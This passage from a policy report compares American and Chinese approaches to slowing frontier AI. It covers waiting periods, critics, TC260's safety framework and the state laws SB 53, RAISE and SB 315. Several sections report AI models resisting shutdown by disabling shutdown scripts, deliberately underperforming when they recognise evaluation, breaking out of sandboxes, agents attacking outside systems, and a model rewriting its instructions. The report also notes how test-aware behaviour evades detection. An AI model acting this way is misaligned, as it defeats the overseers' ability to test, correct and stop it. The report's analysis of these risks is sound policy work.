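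Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October, a month after Amodei's first essay. No one from Meta has been reported as endorsing the essay. Musk endorsed it, but there is no public evidence that xAI has acted on his endorsement.

### What a waiting period would change

Waiting before using a new model to help develop the next one slows a company more if it produces better models more often. If a company finishes one every 60 days and uses each immediately, each model has 60 days to contribute before a better one replaces it. A 14-day wait would remove 14 of those days, or 23%, and a 60-day wait would remove all of them.

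| Time between models | Share lost to a 14-day wait | Share lost to a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 47% | 100% |
| 60 days | 23% | 100% |
| 90 days | 16% | 67% |

Sixty days is close to the recent gap between Anthropic's releases. Claude Fable 5 was already available when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and, on 9 November, Fable 5.2. Those two updates took at least 116 days, an average of at least 58 days each. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra in about the same four months.

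Google released four models in about five weeks, an average of 11 days apart, but they all belong to the Gemini 4 generation, and not every one was an advance on the last. Release dates are also only a rough guide, because the wait starts when training ends, and a company may train models it never sells.

A laboratory can continue its research with the previous model while it waits to use a new one. In a hypothetical case where the new model makes the laboratory 20% more productive, using it without a wait would let the laboratory do as much work in 60 days as it would in 72 with the old model. With a 14-day wait, it would do the equivalent of 69.2 days' work, a loss of about 4%, and with a 60-day wait it would do 60 days' work, a loss of 17%. If the new model doubled productivity instead, the losses would be 12% and 50%. A waiting period therefore slows development only slightly when each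 model is slightly better than the last, and slows it most when improvement is fastest, which is what Amodei wants from a speed limit.

Lifland's group has modelled these proposals in more detail and estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, kept in place throughout the period of rapid improvement, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and for the longer wait the group generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

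Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could perhaps avoid it by making many small improvements, none of them significant alone, if the regulator compared each new model with its immediate predecessor. This would probably be harder if the regulator compared each new model with the last one that had gone through a full wait.

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay sets research back by only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He is talking about competition, while Lifland is talking about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Anthropic could lose customers to a rival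 for six weeks while its research fell only a few days behind, in which case the delay would reduce its sales more than it slowed the technology.

Based on METR's finding, Anthropic works at twice its former speed, so it achieves in six months what used to take a year. The six-week delay would offset less than a quarter of the six months saved, even if all research stopped during it.

### Commercial plans and the charge of self-interest

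The companies' other plans all assume rapid growth. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above the earlier trend, two months after Amodei had called for slower progress. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. These contracts make a long slowdown expensive, because Anthropic will owe the money however fast its models improve. They do not prove that it intends to race, since it can use the compute to serve customers or study safety as well as to train stronger models.

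Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record. They rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss, but other news may have contributed to the rise. Amodei had also written that Anthropic was using Claude to replace software it used to buy, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day.

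Critics see the calls for restraint as part of the sales pitch. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said of Anthropic's leaders in June, "They want people to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take." Anthropic has since backed its statements with some real sacrifices. But Marcus was referring to a pause, which Amodei has now explicitly rejected.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, that the company can revise any that get in its way, and that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself.

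Amodei answers the last point in the sequel, where he asks for regulators who could block Anthropic's own training runs and says that voluntary measures are not enough. Karpf's second point still applies, because Anthropic describes its 14-day wait and other measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Some of the proposed rules could benefit Anthropic by requiring rivals to do what it already does. Others, such as the 60-day minimum, go well beyond its current practice and would burden it at least as much as anyone else.

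Critics allege regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued within hours of the sequel that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and "close the club behind them". Exempting smaller companies reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a start-up would face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor. Le Pogam also says that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, though he leaves its design to others.

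Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI defend their continued releases by saying they meant to moderate the pace, not to stop. The record supports them, and releasing Fable 5.2 broke no promise. The September essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress "will still seem fast". Before its share offering, Anthropic also repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

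But this defence makes the promise hard to test. Neither company has said how fast its models would have improved without pacing, or how fast they should improve with it, so almost any rate of progress would fit their statements. Fable 5.2 is a weak test because Anthropic had finished it before announcing the wait and the pretraining delay. The model now due to start pretraining in January will be a better test.

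### The objection that the steps are too weak

Other critics believe Amodei's warnings and think he should act on them more forcefully. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts that they have "teeth". A company could satisfy the law with a risk report that revealed little, and the major laboratories already test their models before release. The effect of reporting and testing would depend on who audits the reports and whether a bad result stops anything.

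Mowshowitz also finds no argument in the sequel for one of its central claims, that careful companies can make the risks "very small". Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would change his mind, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company is approaching the point where it has promised to stop.

Amodei also doesn't make clear whether he would support a pause that included every country. His first objection to pausing, that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, would no longer apply if those states paused too. His other objections, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, would still apply. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would reject a pause for these reasons alone.

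Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety research will take. Amodei believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and that the United States will therefore probably need China's agreement.

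## How China's developers and government answer calls to slow down

In September, China seemed far from agreeing to a slowdown. Within two days of Amodei's first essay, Chinese state newspapers had described it as a scheme to hold China back, and the Foreign Ministry had complained of fearmongering. On the second day, however, a Chinese standards body published a warning much like his, that AI has begun to improve itself and may escape human control. Officials objected mostly to the proposal's terms, while senior advisers objected to slowing a whole industry over specific concerns. Reports of the debate hardly mention China's AI companies.

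### Officials and state media

Global Times replied first, on Sunday 13 September. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said the real aim was to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) lists the three measures Global Times objected to: a ban on selling China powerful chips and chip-making machines, action against distillation, and tighter security at AI companies to prevent theft of model weights.

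On Monday, China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, called Amodei's essay and its endorsements by Sam Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper said they aimed to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy in Washington and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. The Commerce Ministry saw the essay as further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". The White House had just rejected the slowdown, and Stan (2026) remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

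The Foreign Ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on Monday that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The next day he said the speed of AI development made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and keep AI from "getting out of control". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he wanted the United Nations to play the main role. Guo neither supported nor ruled out a slower pace in these remarks.

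The charge of containment is partly right, since Amodei wants export controls to help preserve the American lead. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times that Amodei accepts the eventual need for Chinese cooperation while trying to slow China down. Those aims are in tension but don't contradict each other, since governments often prefer to negotiate from a position of strength. Weight security is the weakest item on the newspaper's list, because it protects against criminals as well as foreign governments, and China's own safety framework names stolen weights as a risk.

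*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in Global Times on 16 September, quotes Chinese experts who think American executives asking for a slowdown and American politicians refusing one both want to contain China. On this theory, nothing an American could say about the pace of AI would count as evidence of any other motive. One of the experts, Ma Jihua, did make a testable prediction: "No company will actually slow down." Anthropic and OpenAI have since held back some of their work, so he was wrong if he meant it literally. But he was closer to the truth than the companies' announcements suggest, because both have kept releasing stronger models, and Lifland estimates that Anthropic's training delay barely slows its research.

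Official suspicion predated Amodei's essay. In August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote that the "control" Americans proposed would make China accept an order "partly defined by American companies", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. The essay would probably have met some of the same resistance even without its passages on chips.

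### Senior advisers in Hong Kong

Some of China's best-known AI advisers discussed the American proposals at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and OpenAI published their latest versions. They do not set policy, but Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, sits on the national committee that advises the government on AI strategy.

"Development is paramount," Gao said, according to The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post. He thought regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry and should work on making AI trustworthy. He also thought restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

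Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should determine the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. He also said that AI is an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable force of nature.

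Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, sounded more worried. He warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he believes recursive self-improvement is already under way. Still, he did not conclude that development should slow down.

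### What developers have said

In their main reports on the September dispute, Reuters, Bloomberg and Global Times quoted ministries, newspapers and academics, but quoted no executives from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, MiniMax or ByteDance on Amodei's proposal. The executives may have given their views elsewhere.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would interrupt the kind of self-training that Z.ai and MiniMax are working towards.

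The best-known reply from inside a Chinese developer comes from Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post about his work that he published on 13 September and that went viral. Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. He keeps working on such models because he expects other companies to build them anyway, which would end his career just the same.

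Liu's objection to the American companies differs from the one in the state newspapers. He fears that a few technology companies will control the most advanced AI and leave everyone else with weak versions. He wants developers to supply the best models openly and cheaply, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do so. His argument concerns power within societies as well as between countries, so it would apply to a Chinese monopoly too. Liu speaks for himself, and nobody knows how many of his colleagues agree.

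Chinese companies do follow the American debate. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and spoke to researchers and company leaders on condition that he not name them. In the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China*, which Anthropic sponsored, he describes a large Chinese technology company where an AI agent reads American writing on AI safety and reports on it every day. Chinese companies publish few safety rules of their own, and Labenz's best guess is that they see setting standards as the government's job and think they would be overstepping if they did it themselves. The same deference to government could explain why executives leave a politically sensitive proposal to the ministries, though commercial interest would explain it equally well.

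### Evidence and markets

Gong's objection to vested interests is fair, but it applies to everyone in the dispute. Anthropic may gain from rules that bind its rivals, and Z.ai gains if nobody delays its self-training system. The speakers' interests cannot settle how fast AI should develop, which is presumably why Gong wants to rely on evidence.

How well the rule works depends largely on what Gong would count as evidence. If regulators wait for serious accidents, it works for dangers that start small and grow gradually, but badly for a danger whose first clear case could be enormous, such as the botnet Amodei fears. If unsuccessful attacks and worrying test results also count, there is already a good deal of evidence, including the attacks by OpenAI's agents. Gong's proposal for mandatory incident reports, which Amodei also asks for in his first principle, would produce more.

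Aviation is an awkward example for someone who wants markets to set the pace. A new type of airliner may not carry passengers until regulators have certified its design, however many airlines want to buy it. Regulators can also ground aircraft already in service. In March 2019 China's aviation authority was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the cause. These powers are closer to Amodei's request for regulators who can block a model than to leaving the decision to the market. Gong can reply that certification checks a particular aircraft and does not limit how quickly the industry designs new ones. Certification does differ from a waiting period in this way, but it differs much less from Amodei's other principles.

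Markets can also push companies to move faster than most of them would have chosen, because each company gains customers by moving faster, while much of the damage from a model that escapes control would fall on people who never bought it. Liu says in his post that he would gain nothing by slacking off alone, and a single company is in much the same position.

### Rules for systems that exceed their design

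Gao's proposal is attractive because it would stop only the systems that cause concern, whereas a general slowdown would also delay medical research and cheaper software.

These systems are hard to recognise in time. Developers train a frontier model without specifying all its abilities and then find out what it can do, whereas an engineer can state the load a bridge is designed to carry. A rule about exceeding design limits therefore requires someone to write the limits first, and Xue's warning suggests that even the developer may notice a breach only afterwards.

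Testing helps, but it can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model breaks out of its permitted environment in one task out of a thousand. It would have about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 independent trials without breaking out. If customers then gave it a million such tasks a day, it would break out about a thousand times daily. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would be even harder to catch.

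Gao's second condition, rewriting goals, also needs a definition. MiniMax's M2.7 rewrote its working instructions during its hundred rounds of self-improvement, but people had set the goal of a higher test score, so the experiment would probably be allowed. A model that chose its own training data and judged its own results, as Z.ai intends for GLM, would be harder to classify, because the training could change its goals even if its developers never told it to change them.

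How far Gao is from Amodei depends on what he means by "could", which matters more than his slogan about development. If restrictions apply only after a system has exceeded its design, they come too late for the worst cases. If they apply to any system that could exceed it, they might cover every frontier model capable of AI research, and regulators would have to examine each one before its developer put it to work. That would be much like the waiting period. Gao has not said which he means, at least in the published accounts.

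### Leaving China out

China Daily compared the American proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, and added, "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." Outside the United States, only China has a group of companies near the frontier, so an agreement without it could not cover the whole frontier for long.

Global Times gives a more substantial reason, that exclusion would raise "trial-and-error costs" and the risk of losing control. If American and Chinese developers do not tell each other about failures, they may repeat each other's mistakes. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in the party journal Qiushi on the practical problems of governing AI globally, gives an example. It says that companies in dozens of countries suffered losses in 2026 from the same flaws in widely used open-source models, and that incompatible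 disclosure rules delayed the response.

But this is an argument for inviting China, not for or against slowing down once China has joined. Amodei's plan already makes coordination with authoritarian governments its third step. Chinese critics can reasonably object to coming third, after the democracies have agreed on the rules and tightened export controls. They would have a stronger case if Beijing said what it would accept in the first round. China Daily itself wants the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and runaway self-improvement seems to qualify.

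An agreement can also be useful without being global. American companies usually reach new capabilities first, so slowing them down would delay dangerous capabilities, at least until Chinese companies caught up.

### The same danger in Chinese documents

On 14 September, the day of the China Daily editorial, Chinese authorities released the third edition of their AI safety framework at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 wrote the framework, which is not legally binding, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

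TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already tends to accelerate its own development, as models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can predict and control. It also calls for countries to develop shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

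The committee also gives examples. Some models have refused to shut down when told to, and have altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Some have recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately done worse or hidden what they had done. Others have broken out of an isolated environment and into real systems outside to raise their test scores. The last case sounds very much like the OpenAI incident that helped change Amodei's mind, so he and the Chinese committee were probably using the same evidence within two days of each other. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, had already asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that attack outside systems.

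TC260 draws a different conclusion from it. Its principles make innovation and development the "first priority" and risk prevention the starting point and purpose of governance. It wants regulators to respond quickly and keep pace with the technology. President Xi Jinping had made a similar point in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he said that safeguards against loss of control must improve "more rapidly" as AI advances (in the translation Labenz quotes). *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects this and other official warnings. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has a reason to look for signs that China would cooperate.

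The official Chinese answer is to speed up safeguards instead of slowing down the technology, which is reasonable if safety work can keep up. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, described the aim in 2024 as a "45-degree line" on a graph, along which capability and safety rise together. If capability rises by 10 points a year and safety by 5, developers could match the two rates by doubling safety progress. If they don't know how to do that, they would have to halve the growth in capability. Labenz found that China is visibly below the line today, and that people in the Chinese field do not much dispute this. Anyone who accepts Zhou's aim therefore has to support slowing capability development when faster safety research is impossible.

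Qing's Qiushi essay, published on 16 November, has the starkest language. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not intend, which might threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*, the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi's website republished the section containing the warning as a separate article on 27 November, so its editors evidently meant to publish it.

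Qing's proposals are much milder than the essay's warnings. Qing wants red lines but does not say what they should be, and wants to leave industry "reasonable" room to experiment. Because rival countries distrust each other, Qing would begin cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be a sensible way to build trust between governments, but if an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, it leaves the most urgent problem until last. Like Global Times, Qing condemns export controls and exclusive "clubs". The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it shows that a writer in the party's leading journal can call AI a threat to human survival without asking for a slowdown.

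Chinese officials also see American models as part of the danger. The day before TC260 published its framework, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. TC260 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. Someone who defines safety this way can want faster Chinese development for safety reasons, just as Amodei wants to keep an American lead.

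### Control over machines and over speech

A sceptic can read the official language about "control" differently, because the Communist Party also wants to control what people say and Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, argues that Western researchers exaggerate the agreement between the two countries for this reason.

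Its main example is a set of Chinese standards for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. Developers have to test a model with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions at least once a month. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. China Media Project found that sample questions produced with a body that helped draft the standards treated efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. When it asked models from Zhipu and DeepSeek to recommend cultural exchange programmes of this kind, both recited the government's achievements instead.

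In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge on AI safety that some Western researchers welcomed as a sign of consensus. Ten of the signatories later contributed to the standards. A company could therefore do a lot of what it calls safety testing without learning anything about whether its model can escape from a sandbox.

Political control is only part of the explanation, however. A model that disables its shutdown script or hides its abilities from testers is a problem for any government, whatever its views on free speech. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in the previous edition of TC260's framework, as well as the party's constant attention to the content of information. Chinese officials seem to want AI to obey its operators while the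 party keeps control of those operators. Labenz calls the cynical reading incomplete rather than wrong, which fits the documents.

The two aims compete for staff and attention, but the state could use the same tools for either. A regulator that can keep a chatbot off the market over its answers about Taiwan could also keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic proposes placing independent monitors inside companies, which Chinese policy has not done. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* says Chinese policy relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside tests.

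### Delays, chosen and forced

China has slowed its AI companies before. Labenz points out that for about six months in 2023, the authorities kept companies from releasing their ChatGPT competitors while officials wrote the standards. The government accepted a commercial cost to have rules first, while American chatbots were spreading quickly. This is the best precedent for Chinese restraint, but not a very close one, because companies could keep training models while they waited. The authorities were also concerned with what chatbots might say, as well as with physical or technical dangers.

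Other delays show less about attitudes to risk. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry working around its lack of compute, which has forced some companies to postpone models. Government industrial policy and company strategy have also held developers back.

| Delay or restriction | Who chose it | Main reason | What it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
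| Chatbot launches, 2023 | Government | Standards not yet ready | Public release |
| A DeepSeek model, 2025 | Company, under pressure | Too little capacity to serve users | Public release |
| Purchases of Nvidia's H200, 2026 | Government | Protecting Chinese chipmakers | Compute |
| ByteDance's ban on distillation, 2026 | Company | Independence, and perhaps American politics | Capability |
| Zhipu's release calendar, 2026 | Company, under pressure | Lack of chips | Public release |

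The H200 and ByteDance decisions were voluntary, so they show that both the Chinese government and a large Chinese company will accept slower progress for a goal they care about. Neither decision was meant to protect against dangerous AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced pauses in training on safety grounds, but no Chinese developer appears to have done so.

A shortage of chips makes Chinese intentions hard to judge. A company that wants to race and one that would prefer to wait may release models equally slowly if neither can get enough compute. Their intentions would be clearer if a Chinese laboratory had the chips to train a stronger model and waited anyway, or if Beijing told it to wait.

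## Legal duties and written safety promises

Because chips are scarce, it is hard to tell how cautious Chinese developers would be with more computing power, but their legal duties and written promises are easier to check. Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market, usually because of what it might say. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about catastrophes that leave each company to write most of its own safety rules. American companies have published far more detailed promises than Chinese ones, but several American companies have since weakened their promise to stop if a model proves too dangerous.

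### Launching a chatbot in China

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. They apply to services for the public, and their strictest duties fall on services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe how the measures work together with a national standard from 2025. A company goes through roughly these steps:

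1. It prepares documents showing that it trained the model on permitted data and has a plan for monitoring the service.
2. It tests the model for the standard's 31 risks, which include forbidden content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers.
3. It passes a security assessment and registers the model with the regulator before launch.
4. It labels what the model produces. Since September 2025, providers have had to add a notice that people can see or hear to content that could mislead them, and hidden information in the file that identifies the provider.
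5. It monitors the service after launch. If it finds illegal output, it has to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. General cybersecurity rules also give most companies four hours to report a serious incident.

Separate, non-binding emergency guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They cover harmful content, AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and they recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

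The final standard does not require tests for whether AI can copy itself, write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, although a February 2024 draft told providers to pay attention to these abilities. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add such tests, so that a company could register a model only after testing it for catastrophic risks. Companies also do not have to register models they use only internally, so a Chinese laboratory could use an unregistered model to help train its successor.

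Breaking the content rules can lead to prison. A court in Shanghai sentenced two people to four years and 18 months respectively for building an AI app that produced obscene material for profit, according to People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. They have appealed.

Chinese officials sometimes act on dangers that have little to do with speech. In early 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source agent. China's cybersecurity emergency centre warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies.

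### A general AI law that has not arrived

Chinese officials have repeatedly promised in 2026 to speed up work on a general AI law. In March the justice minister, He Rong, spoke of accelerating research on AI legislation, according to WAM's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). In May the State Council, China's cabinet, promised faster "comprehensive legislation". But none of the 14 draft laws it planned to send to the legislature this year concerned AI, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). A deputy justice minister nevertheless named AI legislation as a priority, Global Times reported in *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*.

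The most specific plans came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at China's economic planning agency. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that he promised safety standards covering AI models from development to use. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws. They would get a transition period, and officials would let each industry experiment under supervision.

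These standards could extend Chinese oversight to the period before a company offers a model to the public, and they may come well before a general AI law. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* describes China's usual method as regulating specific problems first and passing a comprehensive law once conditions are right. It forecasts three to five years of work on matters such as data, registration and liability.

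### Three American states

Three American state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, deal with mass harm and contain almost nothing about a chatbot's opinions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. California and New York use nearly the same definition.

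All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a model, developers must publish a summary of the risks they assessed and what they found. They must also report to the state, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. China's registration system does not cover risks from internal use. California's and Illinois's laws also protect employees who report dangers.

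| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
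| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The California details come from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the New York details from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois dates from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

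The laws largely let companies decide what their frameworks contain. According to an official California Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply with the law even if its framework is weak. Illinois also requires an audit of whether the company follows its framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the company cannot tie payment to the result. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. New York's new oversight office can write further reporting rules.

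The fines are small for the largest companies. Anthropic, which had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, took in enough to cover the maximum first fine about every eight minutes and a $3 million fine about every 23. Bad publicity and lawsuits would probably worry it more.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In Illinois, it covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face did little damage, so a similar attack would be reportable in Illinois only if a court read the clause on deception to cover it.

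### Which developers the state laws cover

The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of their maximum speed would reach this threshold in 29 days. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models have passed the threshold so far, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027. The duty to publish a framework applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

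These laws also apply to foreign companies if people in these states can use their models, but some Chinese developers may fall below the limits. Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million was about a fifth of the amount that makes a developer "large". DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the usual estimate, or 3% of the compute limit. Newer Chinese models have probably come much closer. But a developer that saves compute through better algorithms or distillation can build a more capable model before these laws apply to it.

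### The federal position

No federal law imposes similar duties on frontier developers. The Trump administration has set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and has used export controls against some of them, but it has put more effort into limiting state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state rules that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Zhang and colleagues point out that the president generally cannot override these laws without an act of Congress.

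Congress has so far declined to ban state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill, and a second attempt to pass a ban, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise. States would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI for three years, but could still regulate its use. In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and let licensed auditors inspect them every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million.

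The safety duties became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the full House had not voted on it by mid-September. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Her version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. These requirements are milder than the waiting period Amodei wants, but they would give regulators information that they now get mainly from companies' announcements. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and President Trump could veto the bill.

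### One dangerous model under two systems

A developer might build a chatbot that gives acceptable answers about politics but could give someone real help in making a dangerous virus. In China, it could pass the standard tests, because none measures this ability. A regulator who learned of the danger could probably still hold up registration, but the rules do not require anyone to look for it. In California, a large developer would have to publicly describe its assessment and follow its own framework. If the framework allowed the release, SB 53 would not prevent it.

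Chinese rules would keep a harmless chatbot off the market if it spoke freely about the 1989 crackdown at Tiananmen Square, while American state laws would not address that speech. Chinese regulators have more power to stop a launch, but they have mostly used it to control content. The American states have focused on catastrophic risks and given themselves much less power to intervene in advance.

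### How a safety framework works

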